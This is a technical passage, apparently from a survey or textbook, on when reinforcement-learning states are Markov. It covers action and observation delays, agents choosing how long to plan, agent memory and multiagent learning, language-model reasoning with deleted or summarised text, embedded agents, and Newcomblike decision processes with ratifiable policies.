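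The enlarged state restores the Markov property without restoring what the agent has lost by acting late. Derman and colleagues illustrate the loss with a system that has two states and switches between them with probability p at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 if its action matches the state at the moment the action takes effect. The best it can do is to match with probability

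(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

when p is at least 0.5. With p = 0.9, it earns 1 per step without a delay, 0.90 with a delay of one step, 0.66 with five and 0.50 with 25. With the longest delay it might as well guess. Its state is perfectly Markov throughout, but nothing known at the time of the choice says much about conditions 25 steps later.

### Delays that vary

When delays are random, the controller may need to know how old its latest reading is, as well as its recent actions. Suppose the crane responds to commands at once, but its position readings are sometimes one step old and sometimes two. The latest reading is 5 m, and the last two commands were "right" and then "left". If the reading is one step old, only "left" has taken effect since, so the crane is at 4 m. If the reading is two steps old, both commands have taken effect since, so the crane is back at 5 m.

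Ramstedt and colleagues therefore define a state with four parts: the latest observation to arrive, the last K actions, the age of the observation, and the delay of the action that influenced it. K is the largest possible total delay. Recording the two delays also helps predict later ones, because delays are not independent. For instance, if no new observation arrives, the age of the latest one rises by one step.

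In principle, K could be huge. The researchers measured delays between a computer and a flying robot over WiFi, and a few lasted as long as a second, or 50 of their 20-millisecond steps. But messages delayed by more than 80 milliseconds almost always arrived after a newer message had made them useless, so the system could discard them, and a short list of actions was enough. Even with the enlarged state, none of the three algorithms they compared learned to control a simulated four-legged robot under these delays.

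A simpler solution is to make every delay as long as the longest one. Lee and colleagues have their agent hold each observation until it reaches the maximum age before using it. This makes the delay constant, so the agent no longer needs to record ages. In their experiments, the agent performed nearly identically to one with a constant delay of the maximum length, and better than rival methods for random delays. However, they drew the delays uniformly from a range, so long delays were as common as short ones. If most observations arrive after one step and a few after 20, an agent loses much more by always acting on information 20 steps old.

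Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, study agents that don't know, when they choose an action, how long it will take to reach the machine. Time stamps, which can reveal the age of an observation, don't solve this because the arrival time is still unknown when the agent sends the command. Several commands may be in transit at once, and the agent can't tell which have arrived. The commands in transit are hidden variables, so the process is partially observable even if the sensors report everything about the machine.

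Wikman and colleagues' agent sends a table of actions instead of a single action. Each row is for a different arrival time, and a device attached to the machine picks the row that fits. The crane's controller might send "left if this arrives after one step, right if it arrives after two". Later entries in each row cover steps on which nothing new arrives. The device also reports which actions it is holding and how late they were, which helps the agent estimate what is still on its way. They report higher average returns than competing methods in every benchmark but one, where the difference was within the margin of variation.

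### Predicting ahead

The queue of pending actions matters mainly because it determines the state in which the next action will take effect. If the crane is at 5 m and the pending commands are "right", "right" and "left", it will be at 6 m when the next command takes effect. Many other queues lead to 6 m, and the best next command is the same for all of them.

The Delayed-Q algorithm of Derman and colleagues uses this to avoid the enlarged state. It starts from the observed state, applies a learned model of the environment once for each pending action, and then chooses the best action for the predicted state. It still reads the queue but doesn't learn a separate value for each possible queue. With a delay of three steps, the crane's controller learns values for ten positions instead of 80 combinations of position and queue. In the maze, the number of training episodes needed to reach a fixed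 reward grew linearly with the delay for Delayed-Q and exponentially for the learner with the enlarged state.

Delayed-Q did better than the alternatives in 39 of 42 experiments, with delays of up to 25 steps. It had an advantage on the Atari games because it predicted the future with the game simulator itself rather than a learned model. In a noisy version of the pole-balancing task, where it had to learn its model, a perfect model might have raised the reward by 20 to 30%.

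A single predicted state also leaves out uncertainty. Derman and colleagues describe an object that tends to keep moving away from the centre once it leaves. After a long delay, it is equally likely to be far to the left or far to the right. The average of these positions is the centre, so an agent that plans for the average chooses an action for a place where the object almost certainly won't be. Predicting a belief state instead would solve this, but it would take more computation.

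The paper also claims that a policy can ignore the queue. According to one of its theorems, for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the observed state and the time does equally well. An example casts doubt on this. Suppose pressing a button toggles a lamp, each press takes effect one step after the agent chooses it, and the lamp also toggles by itself with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent earns 1 if a press takes effect while the lamp is on, or if no press takes effect while it is off. An agent that remembers its pending choice can predict the lamp's next state correctly 90% of the time, and so earns 0.9 per step on average. An agent that sees only the lamp and a clock can match this only if it always knows its last choice. Because the lamp toggles at random, it can know this only if that choice did not depend on the lamp. But to average 0.9 at every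 step, its choices have to depend on the lamp, so it cannot match the first agent.

### Choosing how long to plan

In all these cases something outside the agent's control sets the delay, but an agent that plans can often choose how long to plan, and so influence the state in which it acts. Suppose a player being chased picks the right turning 60% of the time after one frame of thought and 90% of the time after three. If there is a 10% chance of being caught in each extra frame, thinking for three frames succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73, which is better than 0.60. If the pursuer is closer and the chance is 30%, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.7² ≈ 0.44, and the player should act after one frame.

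In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make this choice. The agents plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. A neural network suggests which moves to examine, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. More simulations lead to better moves but take longer.

The game won't wait for the search, so the agent needs something to do in the meantime. For this the researchers use a reflex policy, which is the planner's own network without any search. It produces an action in about two milliseconds. In Pac-Man, Snake and a version of Tetris in which the pieces keep falling, the agent chooses a number of frames k from 1 to 4 and then does the following:

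1. It starts a search from the current state that will last k frames, with 32 simulations per frame.
2. During the first k − 1 frames, it plays the actions that the reflex policy suggests.
3. In the last frame, it plays the action that the search has found, and then chooses a new k.

The search first simulates the same k − 1 reflex actions, so it plans for the state the environment will be in when its answer arrives. Delayed-Q uses the same idea, except that here the agent chooses the delay.

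A small network called the gate uses the current observation, some of the planner's internal features and its estimate of how well the game is going to pick k. Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could in principle lead to an endless regress, but in practice one pass through the gate takes a tiny fraction of the time of a search.

### Decisions with unequal gaps

The time between the gate's decisions varies, so the right model is a semi-Markov decision process. In an ordinary MDP each decision leads to a new state one step later, but here it leads to a new state k steps later. For each k there is a kernel and an expected reward:

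P_k(s' | s) = P(S_{t+k} = s' | S_t = s, the agent chooses k)

R_k(s) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} | S_t = s, the agent chooses k ]

If g(k | s) is the probability that the gate chooses k, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = Σₖ g(k | s) × ( R_k(s) + γᵏ Σ_{s'} P_k(s' | s) V(s') )

The factor γᵏ replaces γ because k frames have passed. If a four-frame plan counted as one step, the rewards that follow it would be discounted too little.

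The game state is Markov when the gate makes a decision, because no search is under way and everything that happens until the next decision depends only on the current state, the chosen k and fresh randomness. The game state is not Markov partway through a plan. Two Tetris games could have identical boards and falling pieces, but with a planned action due in the next frame in one game and two frames later in the other.

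Enlarging the state could repair this too, but the state would have to include k, the number of frames that have passed and the position from which the search began. Muppidi and colleagues instead treat the whole plan as one extended action, called an option, and leave out the moments in between. They argue that Ramstedt and Pal's enlarged state suits a fixed delay, whereas here the delay changes with every decision and the agent keeps acting while it waits.

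### What the gate learned

The researchers also tested the gate on Speed Hex and Speed Go, two board games in which the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but the player's clock runs down. The gate chose between 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations per move in Hex, and between 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go. The state has to include the remaining time, because a long search can be best for a given board early on the clock and a quick move best near the end. When the clock ran out, the reflex policy played the remaining moves.

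| Game | Best fixed planning time | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, points | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris, points | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake, points | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex, average result | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go, average result | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The results for Hex and Go are average scores from head-to-head games over five clock settings, where 0.5 means the players are equally strong. Hand-written rules for dividing up the time scored at most 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go. In the other three games, the planner averaged 32 simulations per frame for every choice of k, so the gate's advantage there comes from when it used the simulations rather than how many it had.

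Danger made the gate react faster in Pac-Man but plan for longer in Tetris. In Pac-Man, it reacted quickly when a ghost was near and planned for four frames when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on nearly empty boards and planned for longer on crowded ones, where a badly placed piece does more harm. It never chose three frames in Tetris, although that was the best fixed choice. In Snake, it mostly reacted quickly, but it chose three frames 13.5% of the time just after the snake had eaten and grown, compared with 3.2% otherwise.

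In a version of Speed Hex where a player who ran out of time lost the game, the gate averaged 0.893 against an opponent that always used 128 simulations. Muppidi and colleagues consider this an easier test because an agent can do well just by watching the clock.

Performance depends heavily on the quality of the underlying planner. In Tetris with a fixed two-frame delay, a planner trained with a one-frame delay scored 85.0, while one trained with a two-frame delay scored 11.4, each with its best number of simulations. The gate learned on top of a fixed planner, so it is unclear how well the two would work if they learned together. The method also relies on a perfect simulator, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

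### When computation time is itself uncertain

During training, a plan with k = 3 took exactly three frames, because the researchers fixed the number of simulations per frame. Planning time is less regular on real computers, so the researchers tested whether this mattered by running the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. They tried three games, three types of processor and five speeds from 8 to 12 frames a second. The fastest type rarely missed a deadline, and the slowest failed only at the highest frame rates. At nine frames a second, the scores were close to those in simulation.

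These tests support the model for searches of nearly constant length. A larger state that records the pending actions and their timing can handle any delay whose length is fixed or known. A search that stops when it finds a good enough answer is harder to model, because nobody knows in advance when it will finish.

Suppose a crane rolls to the right at one metre per second until its controller finishes a search and stops it. If every search has a one-in-three chance of finishing in the next second, however long it has already run, then the crane's position and whether the controller is still searching form a Markov state. If every search takes exactly three seconds, the state must also include how long the search has been running, because that determines whether it will finish in the next second.

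A counter of elapsed time isn't enough if the running time depends on what the controller is computing. Two controllers may start at the same moment with their cranes in the same place, but one may need only another second because it kept useful results from an earlier search, while the other may need five. The cranes have the same position, speed and elapsed time, but one will stop at 6 m and the other at 10 m. To predict where a crane will stop, the model needs either the contents of the controller's unfinished computation or a probability distribution over how much longer the computation will take.

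## The agent's memory and learning as part of the state

The agent's unfinished search helps determine where the crane will stop, even though the search is part of the agent and not its environment. The agent's memories and everything it has learned can also affect what happens next. A model can account for all of these by including the agent in the state.

Let W_t stand for everything outside the agent at time t, and M_t for the agent's internal state, meaning its memory, parameters and unfinished computation. In the most general version, each depends on both:

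P(W_{t+1} | W_t, M_t)

P(M_{t+1} | W_t, M_t)

If W and M together include everything that carries over from one step to the next, the pair (W_t, M_t) has the Markov property. Its graph has four arrows per step, from each of W_t and M_t to each of W_{t+1} and M_{t+1}. The action has no node of its own because it is part of how M_t affects W_{t+1}.

A common simplification is that the world and the agent take turns, so that each stays the same while the other changes. If the world moves first, the second line becomes

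P(M_{t+1} | M_t, W_{t+1})

This removes the arrow from W_t to M_{t+1} and adds one from W_{t+1} to M_{t+1}. The old state of the world can then affect the agent's new internal state only through the new state of the world or through what the agent already remembers. This pattern fits a chess program that computes only on its own turn, but not a crane that keeps rolling while its controller computes. Shorter time steps make the assumption more accurate. A crane moving at one metre per second travels only a centimetre in a hundredth of a second. As the steps get shorter, the difference between taking turns and changing together disappears.

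### A lamp on a four-step counter

Suppose an agent has a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent switches a lamp off at 0 and 1 and on at 2 and 3, and each command takes effect by the next step.

| Counter | Lamp now | Action | Lamp at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off | off |
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | on |

The lamp alone is not Markov. When it is off, it will stay off if it was on a step ago, but come on if it was also off a step ago. The lamp and the counter together are Markov, because each row of the table determines the next. The lamp is also Markov given the action, because after the command "on" it will be on, whatever happened earlier.

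Two successive lamp states are enough to predict the next one, because the lamp is always the opposite of what it was two steps before. But no lamp state causes another. If someone holds the lamp on at a step when it would have been off, this rule predicts that it will be off two steps later. It will actually be on, because holding the lamp on doesn't affect the counter.

### When the action is enough

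An ordinary MDP has no variable for the agent's internal state. Leaving it out is safe if the action screens off the agent's internal state from the next state of the environment:

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, M_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

Here S_t is the modeller's summary of the environment. Suppose S and M together are Markov, and let h be the earlier history. Averaging over the possible internal states m gives

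P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, h) = Σₘ P(m | S_t, A_t, h) × P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, m)

If the condition holds, the last factor is the same for every m, so the sum is P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t). We may be able to infer a lot about the agent from the history, such as the value of its counter, but this doesn't help us predict the next state once we know the current state and action. For the same reason, an agent's learning need not change the transition kernel. A heating controller that learns a better policy uses the switch at different times, but this doesn't change what the switch does.

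The condition can fail because S_t leaves out part of the environment. In the locked door example, the robot's memory of turning the key helps predict whether a pull will open the door, but only because the state omits the lock.

It can also fail because the internal state affects the environment other than through the action. One would tell the two cases apart by changing M_t while holding the action and the rest of the world fixed, and seeing whether the next state changes.

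Standard definitions rule out the second kind of failure. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment as a function from histories to probabilities of observations. Swapping actions and observations turns any agent into an environment and any environment into an agent. The environment's only inputs are past actions and observations, so if two agents have the same history and take the same action, the probabilities of the next observation are the same for both, even if their internal computations differ.

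Abel and colleagues measure influence across this boundary with directed information. At each step, this is how much the actions so far reveal about the new observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. If the agent tossed a fair coin to set the lamp, directed information would be one bit per step from the actions to the lamp and zero in the other direction. With the counter starting from a known position, directed information is zero in both directions, because everything is already predictable. Yet the agent controls the lamp completely in both cases. They therefore take the highest value over a range of possible agents, called empowerment. For the lamp, empowerment is one bit per step.

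### Other routes into the world

For a physical agent, the boundary between agent and environment is less clear. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state. They call an agent sensitive to a part of the environment if that part can change how any of these work. A simulated agent might, for example, need to collect some resource to keep seeing clearly. In the extreme case, the agent reaches a point where its actions have no effect. A robot with a flat battery stays where it is when its controller chooses "forward", so its position and the command alone don't predict its next position. Adding the battery's charge to the state solves this.

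Computation can affect the world through heat. Suppose the controller of the heated room runs on a computer in that room and makes a long plan every third hour. In those hours, the computer's heat raises the chance of a cold room becoming warm with the heater off from 0.1 to 0.4. If cold hours with the heater off are spread evenly over the three-hour cycle, the average chance is 0.2. But someone who has worked out the cycle from past temperatures will predict 0.4 for every third hour and 0.1 for the others.

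To fix this, the model can treat the computer's heat as a second output alongside the heater switch. It can leave out the rest of the agent's internal state, because planning affects the temperature only through the heat. Given both outputs, the room is Markov. But to plan several hours ahead, the agent must also predict its own heat. The present heat isn't enough for that, because an idle hour may be followed by another idle hour or by a planning hour, so the state must also include the position in the three-hour timetable.

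If the agent and the simulator share a processor, the agent's computation can change how the simulated world moves, in addition to taking time. Suppose a simulated ball normally moves 1 m per step, but only 0.5 m when the agent is searching hard, because the search takes processor time from the simulator. The state should then include the simulator's share of processor time during the step. Running the agent and the simulator on separate machines would remove this effect.

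A file can affect what happens long after an agent writes it. Suppose an agent writes "backup complete" in a file on Monday, and on Friday it starts a clean-up program that deletes the original documents only if it finds that note. A state that lists only the documents isn't enough to predict what the program will do. Adding the last few steps may not help, because the agent could have written the note at any earlier time, so the state has to include the file. One can count the file as part of the agent's memory or as part of the environment, and the joint process is Markov either way. But the action screens off the agent's internal state from the environment's next state only if the file counts as part of the environment.

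### Several agents learning at once

Other agents are also part of the environment, and they have their own internal states. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor every day and pass smoothly if both keep left or both keep right. The second robot keeps left with probability p. After each meeting, it moves p halfway towards 1 if the first robot kept left, and halfway towards 0 if the first kept right.

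If p starts at 0.5 and the first robot keeps left twice, p rises to 0.75 and then 0.875. If the first robot keeps right and then left, p falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both cases the first robot sees the same corridor and has just kept left. But if it keeps left again, it will pass smoothly with probability 0.875 in the first case and 0.625 in the second.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) says that the Markov property fails for a single agent when the other agents are learning, but holds if they follow fixed policies, including random ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) says that the problem is worse when agents know less about each other's policies.

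In the corridor, adding p to the state restores the Markov property, because p and the first robot's action determine the next p. If the second robot changed on a fixed timetable instead of responding to the first, adding the time to the state would be enough. If a neural network controlled the second robot, the state would have to include the network's parameters and anything else its learning uses, such as stored records of old meetings. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the general case as a Markov chain of joint policies, provided that each agent's learning rule is Markovian. Including the other agents' policies in the state also shows that an agent can influence them. The first robot can teach the second to keep left by always keeping left itself, and the paper's algorithm accounts for such effects.

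Recording both robots' actions would also work. The result of a meeting is certain given both actions, however much either robot has learned, because the actions screen off both internal states. But the first robot has to choose before it sees what the second one does, so it still needs p to make a good decision.

### When the state is a text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, set out the MDP that researchers usually leave implicit when they train such models to reason at length. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added:

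s_{t+1} = s_t ⊕ a_t

The operator ⊕ appends a_t to s_t. This state is Markov by construction because it is the complete history, including each output.

The causal claim is also easy to check here, since anyone can edit the text and let the model continue. If the text is the model's only input and its parameters stay fixed, each continuation is as probable after an edited text as after an identical text that the model generated. Setting the state, unlike holding the needle of the water gauge, therefore leads to next states with the probabilities given by the transition kernel. Earlier text affects the next state directly, because the next state contains it, and also through the choice of the next token.

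The drawback is that the state keeps growing. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

### Deleting the older text

Aghajohari and colleagues limit the size of the state with a method called Delethink. The model first writes up to about 8,000 tokens. A program then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the answer (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats. With five chunks, the model can write 24,000 tokens while never reading much more than 8,000 at once.

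After a deletion, the next text still depends only on the current one, because the model reads only the shortened text. But the deletion can remove something the model needs. For example, a model that counts votes by only listing the ballots can't recover the count once the early ones are deleted. It can avoid this by writing down a running total after each ballot, because the total survives every deletion. Rewarding correct answers in training makes the model more likely to write down what it will need later.

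The program must also clear the intermediate results that a transformer stores for each token it has read, because the results stored for the last 4,000 tokens depend on the deleted text. If they remained, the deleted text would still influence what the model wrote next, and the visible text would no longer be a complete state.

The shortened text leaves out how many chunks the model has used. A run stops after the fifth chunk, so a model in its second chunk has more time left than one with the same text in its fifth. Aghajohari and colleagues found that some models not trained with Delethink improved when they used it with long budgets, and suggest that these models wrote for longer because they seemed to have plenty of room left.

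In their main experiment, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. With the same budget of 24,000 tokens, Delethink matched or outperformed training on the full text. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse than Delethink. When they later allowed up to 128,000 tokens, the Delethink model kept improving, while the model trained on the full text levelled off. They estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens would take 7 months on a single H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months without it. Below about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more computation because it processes many tokens twice.

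How much text the state needs depends on the model and the task. With 8,000-token chunks, cutting the text carried over from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to one family of models with up to 14 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, did better on mathematics and coding when it carried over more. With 2,000-token chunks, untrained models in the first family almost never finished within the budget. Crosswords were chosen as a hard test because a solver has to keep track of the words it has already found. On 7×7 grids, two large models that had not trained with Delethink did about as well with it as without it, but on 14×14 grids they did worse with it.

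### Summaries and explicit states

A model can also write a summary and continue from that. *ReSum* (2026) reports that training models to periodically summarise their own reasoning raised accuracy by 4% and shortened the reasoning by 18.6%.

Training a model to continue from summaries can go wrong if the writer of the training examples had seen more than the summary. *InftyThink+* (2026) warns that the model may then learn to introduce details that its summary doesn't support. This resembles the prize-or-frog game, with the deleted reasoning as the hidden prize. In the training examples, the deleted reasoning influences both the summary and the continuation, so the summary doesn't screen off the continuation from the earlier text. When the model works on its own, it has only the summary, so the details it adds may be guesses presented as if they came from the earlier text.

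Some tasks provide a state that is better than any summary of the history. In a board puzzle, the current position contains everything that matters, and many different sequences of moves lead to it. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles, giving it either its past actions or the current position. The puzzles included Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the squares.

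| Puzzle | Accuracy with past actions | Accuracy with current position |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

They illustrate the difference with a combination lock that requires ten correct choices in a row and sends the agent back to the start after a mistake. A small network given the agent's position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while a network given only the agent's past actions had not opened the lock after 800,000. Both inputs are Markov, since the past actions determine the position, but the second network had to learn which histories were equivalent.

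Part of the gain on the puzzles may instead come from using a separate transition function, which updates the position after each move so that the language model doesn't have to work it out. This function can be the puzzle program or a second trained model. A compact state would also be harder to write down for most conversations than for a Sudoku.

### An agent inside a larger Markov process

In these examples, the boundary between agent and environment is set in advance. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, instead start with a single Markov process and look for the agent inside it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, so the whole grid is Markov. The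 grid can also simulate any computer.

An agent in such a world is an automaton, a simple machine made of some of that world's cells. It has input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. One rule uses the input and the internal state to choose the output, and another uses them to update the internal state. In reinforcement learning, the first rule would be the policy and the second would be the learning rule.

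The boundary bᵏ(Θ) is the set of outside cells that, together with the internal cells, determine the internal state k steps later. In the Game of Life, a 3×3 block of internal cells has a boundary of 16 cells for one step and 40 for two. The condition in Proposition 2 of the paper is that, for some k,

bᵏ(Θ) = X

The input cells are therefore the only outside cells that can affect the internal state during those k steps, so the agent's next internal state depends only on its present internal state and its input. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable MDP. The whole grid is Markov, but the agent observes only its input cells, not the distant cells that will affect those inputs later.

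A bigger memory would raise this limit but not remove it, because the grid is endless and the agent is finite. For example, a counter with four internal states and no input can't produce a pattern that takes more than four steps to repeat.

Proposition 2 requires the world to affect the agent's interior only through the inputs. It does not require the interior to affect the world only through the action, which the screening-off condition does require. In the Game of Life, an internal cell affects any outside cell next to it, much as the computer's heat affects the room. The proof avoids this difficulty by using the whole grid, including the agent, as the state of the partially observable MDP. This state leaves nothing out, but it also determines what the agent does. To ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same state, we have to imagine someone overriding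 its output cells.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent smaller than its world should never stop learning, and they designed a test of how well an agent can keep learning. The test measures interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. No program can calculate interactivity exactly, so they approximate it with two predictors of the agent's future actions, one that keeps learning and a frozen copy. The agent trains to choose actions that the learning predictor can predict but the frozen copy can't.

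The main experiment has no outside world, and the agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. If its policy were fixed, each action would depend only on the one before, so the actions alone would be Markov. But the policy keeps learning, so the same action can lead to different next actions at different times, as the same lamp state did in the example with the counter. A Markov state therefore also has to include the parameters of the policy and the predictor, and any running averages that the training method keeps.

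A linear policy network sustained its interactivity, and its actions formed a slowly changing wave. Adding layers increased interactivity a lot, and widening them increased it slightly. A network with the usual nonlinear units (ReLUs) collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. These networks had at most four layers, but the training method looked ten steps ahead, which made them behave like networks up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this depth can make training unstable and may explain part of the difference between the linear and ReLU networks.

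## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

The second robot in the corridor adapted to what the first had done at earlier meetings. People can also adapt to what they expect a machine to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that experiments by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The experiment might show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if such cars become common and always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested.

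The experiment correctly measures the effect of driving carefully for one day, but not what happens once everybody knows the car always drives carefully.

### An arrow from the policy

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transitions and rewards can depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the state and the action. The transition kernel becomes P(s' | s, a, π). Here π is the whole policy, including the probabilities of actions that the agent did not take.

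In the causal graph of an ordinary MDP, a node for the policy has arrows only to the actions. In a Newcomblike process, it also has arrows directly to the next state and the reward. The action then no longer screens off the agent's internal state from what happens next, so a model of the process can't safely omit the agent.

While the agent's policy π stays fixed, the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a, π) are fixed too, and the states form a Markov chain. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes the responsive parts of the environment as "dependants", whose policies are functions of the agent's policy, so fixing the agent's policy also fixes theirs. When the agent learns, its policy changes, and the transition probabilities change with it. Earlier rewards shaped the current policy, so they can help predict the next state even when we know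 the current state and action.

### Two boxes

The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In one version, an open box always holds 1, and a closed box holds either 10 or nothing. The agent can take either the closed box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor samples one action from the agent's policy and puts 10 in the closed box if that action is to take the closed box alone. The agent then draws its action separately from the same policy.

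If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, that action earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 1. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 9p + 1

| p | Closed box only | Both boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

At every value of p, taking both boxes earns 1 more than taking one, yet the best policy is to always take one. A learner that keeps its estimates of the two actions up to date and gradually shifts towards the better one will take both boxes more and more often. Both estimates fall as it does so, but the gap between them stays at 1, so the learner ends up at p = 0, where it always takes both boxes and earns 1 instead of the 10 it would earn by always taking one.

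Regret, a common measure of how well an agent learns, has the same flaw. It is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned in the same rounds. An agent that always takes only the closed box has a regret of 1 per round, because the two boxes together held 11, while an agent that always takes both has none. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a similar problem in which minimising regret means choosing the policy with the lowest actual reward.

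The answer reverses if the agent draws its random number first and the predictor uses that number and the policy to work out what the agent will do. Taking only the closed box then always earns 10 and taking both earns 1, whatever p is. Because the reward depends only on the action, this is an ordinary MDP with one state. An agent that learns action values will soon take only the closed box.

Even in this version, the action doesn't cause the money to be in the box. If someone forced the agent to take both boxes after the predictor had put 10 in the closed one, the agent would get 11. The agent's draw and its policy determine both the action and the contents of the box. But as long as the agent acts on its own draw, ordinary conditional probabilities lead it to the best policy.

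### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action, given how the environment responds to that policy. In symbols, π(a | s) can be above zero only if

q_π(a | s) = maxₐ' q_π(a' | s)

where q_π(a | s) is the expected return from taking a in s when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. In the two-box game, only p = 0 passes. The idea comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects still has the highest expected value once one has made the decision. Whether this is a good rule is disputed, and here it recommends earning 1.

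In other cases the ratifiable policy is also the best. In Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already chosen a city by sampling from the man's policy. Survival is worth 10. If the man goes to Damascus with probability x, going there earns 10(1 − x) on average and going to Aleppo earns 10x. The only ratifiable policy is x = 0.5, which earns 5, while always choosing the same city earns nothing. In an ordinary MDP, some optimal policy is deterministic.

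A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes the response only slightly. Freezing the environment's response to a policy π leaves an ordinary MDP, whose best policies are called best replies to π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it is a best reply to itself. Every policy has at least one best reply, and any mixture of best replies to the same policy is also a best reply to it. Continuity ensures that if a sequence of policies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy is a best reply to itself.

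Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose the man chooses Damascus with probability x, and Death goes to whichever city he is more likely to choose, or to Damascus if they are equally likely. If x is at least 0.5, Aleppo is safe, so the man's best policy is x = 0. If x is below 0.5, Damascus is safe, so his best policy is x = 1. No value of x is the best response to itself, so no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues expect continuity to be common in practice, since it may be impossible to read exact probabilities from a program's code, but others can always estimate them by sampling.

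Bell and colleagues' main result is that a learner of action values can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. If the policy converges, the environment's response does too, and a learner that keeps trying every action ends up with accurate estimates. If the policy still took an inferior action with some fixed probability, the estimates would be higher for another action and the learner would stop taking the inferior one, so the policy wouldn't have converged. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes almost only the actions with the highest estimates. Bell and colleagues also show that the estimates become accurate for Q-learning and two related methods in continuous environments, given suitable learning rates.

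A learner that stops trying some actions may never correct its estimates of them. The policy it settles on then only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so an agent that never tries taking both boxes can keep earning 10.

The best policy may not even be weakly ratifiable. Suppose one action earns 1 and a second earns 0, but both lose 100(x − 0.5)², where x is the probability of taking the first. The best policy is x = 0.505, which earns about 0.5. An agent that learns action values can't settle on this policy, because the first action always has the higher value. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take the first action, which earns −24.

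### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't reach a ratifiable policy even when it is the best one. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for a small share ε of the time, when it tries another. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so the learner's policy never settles.

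A softmax learner can mix actions because it gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. Lowering its "temperature" makes it favour the action with the highest estimate more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the game in which going to Aleppo earns 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

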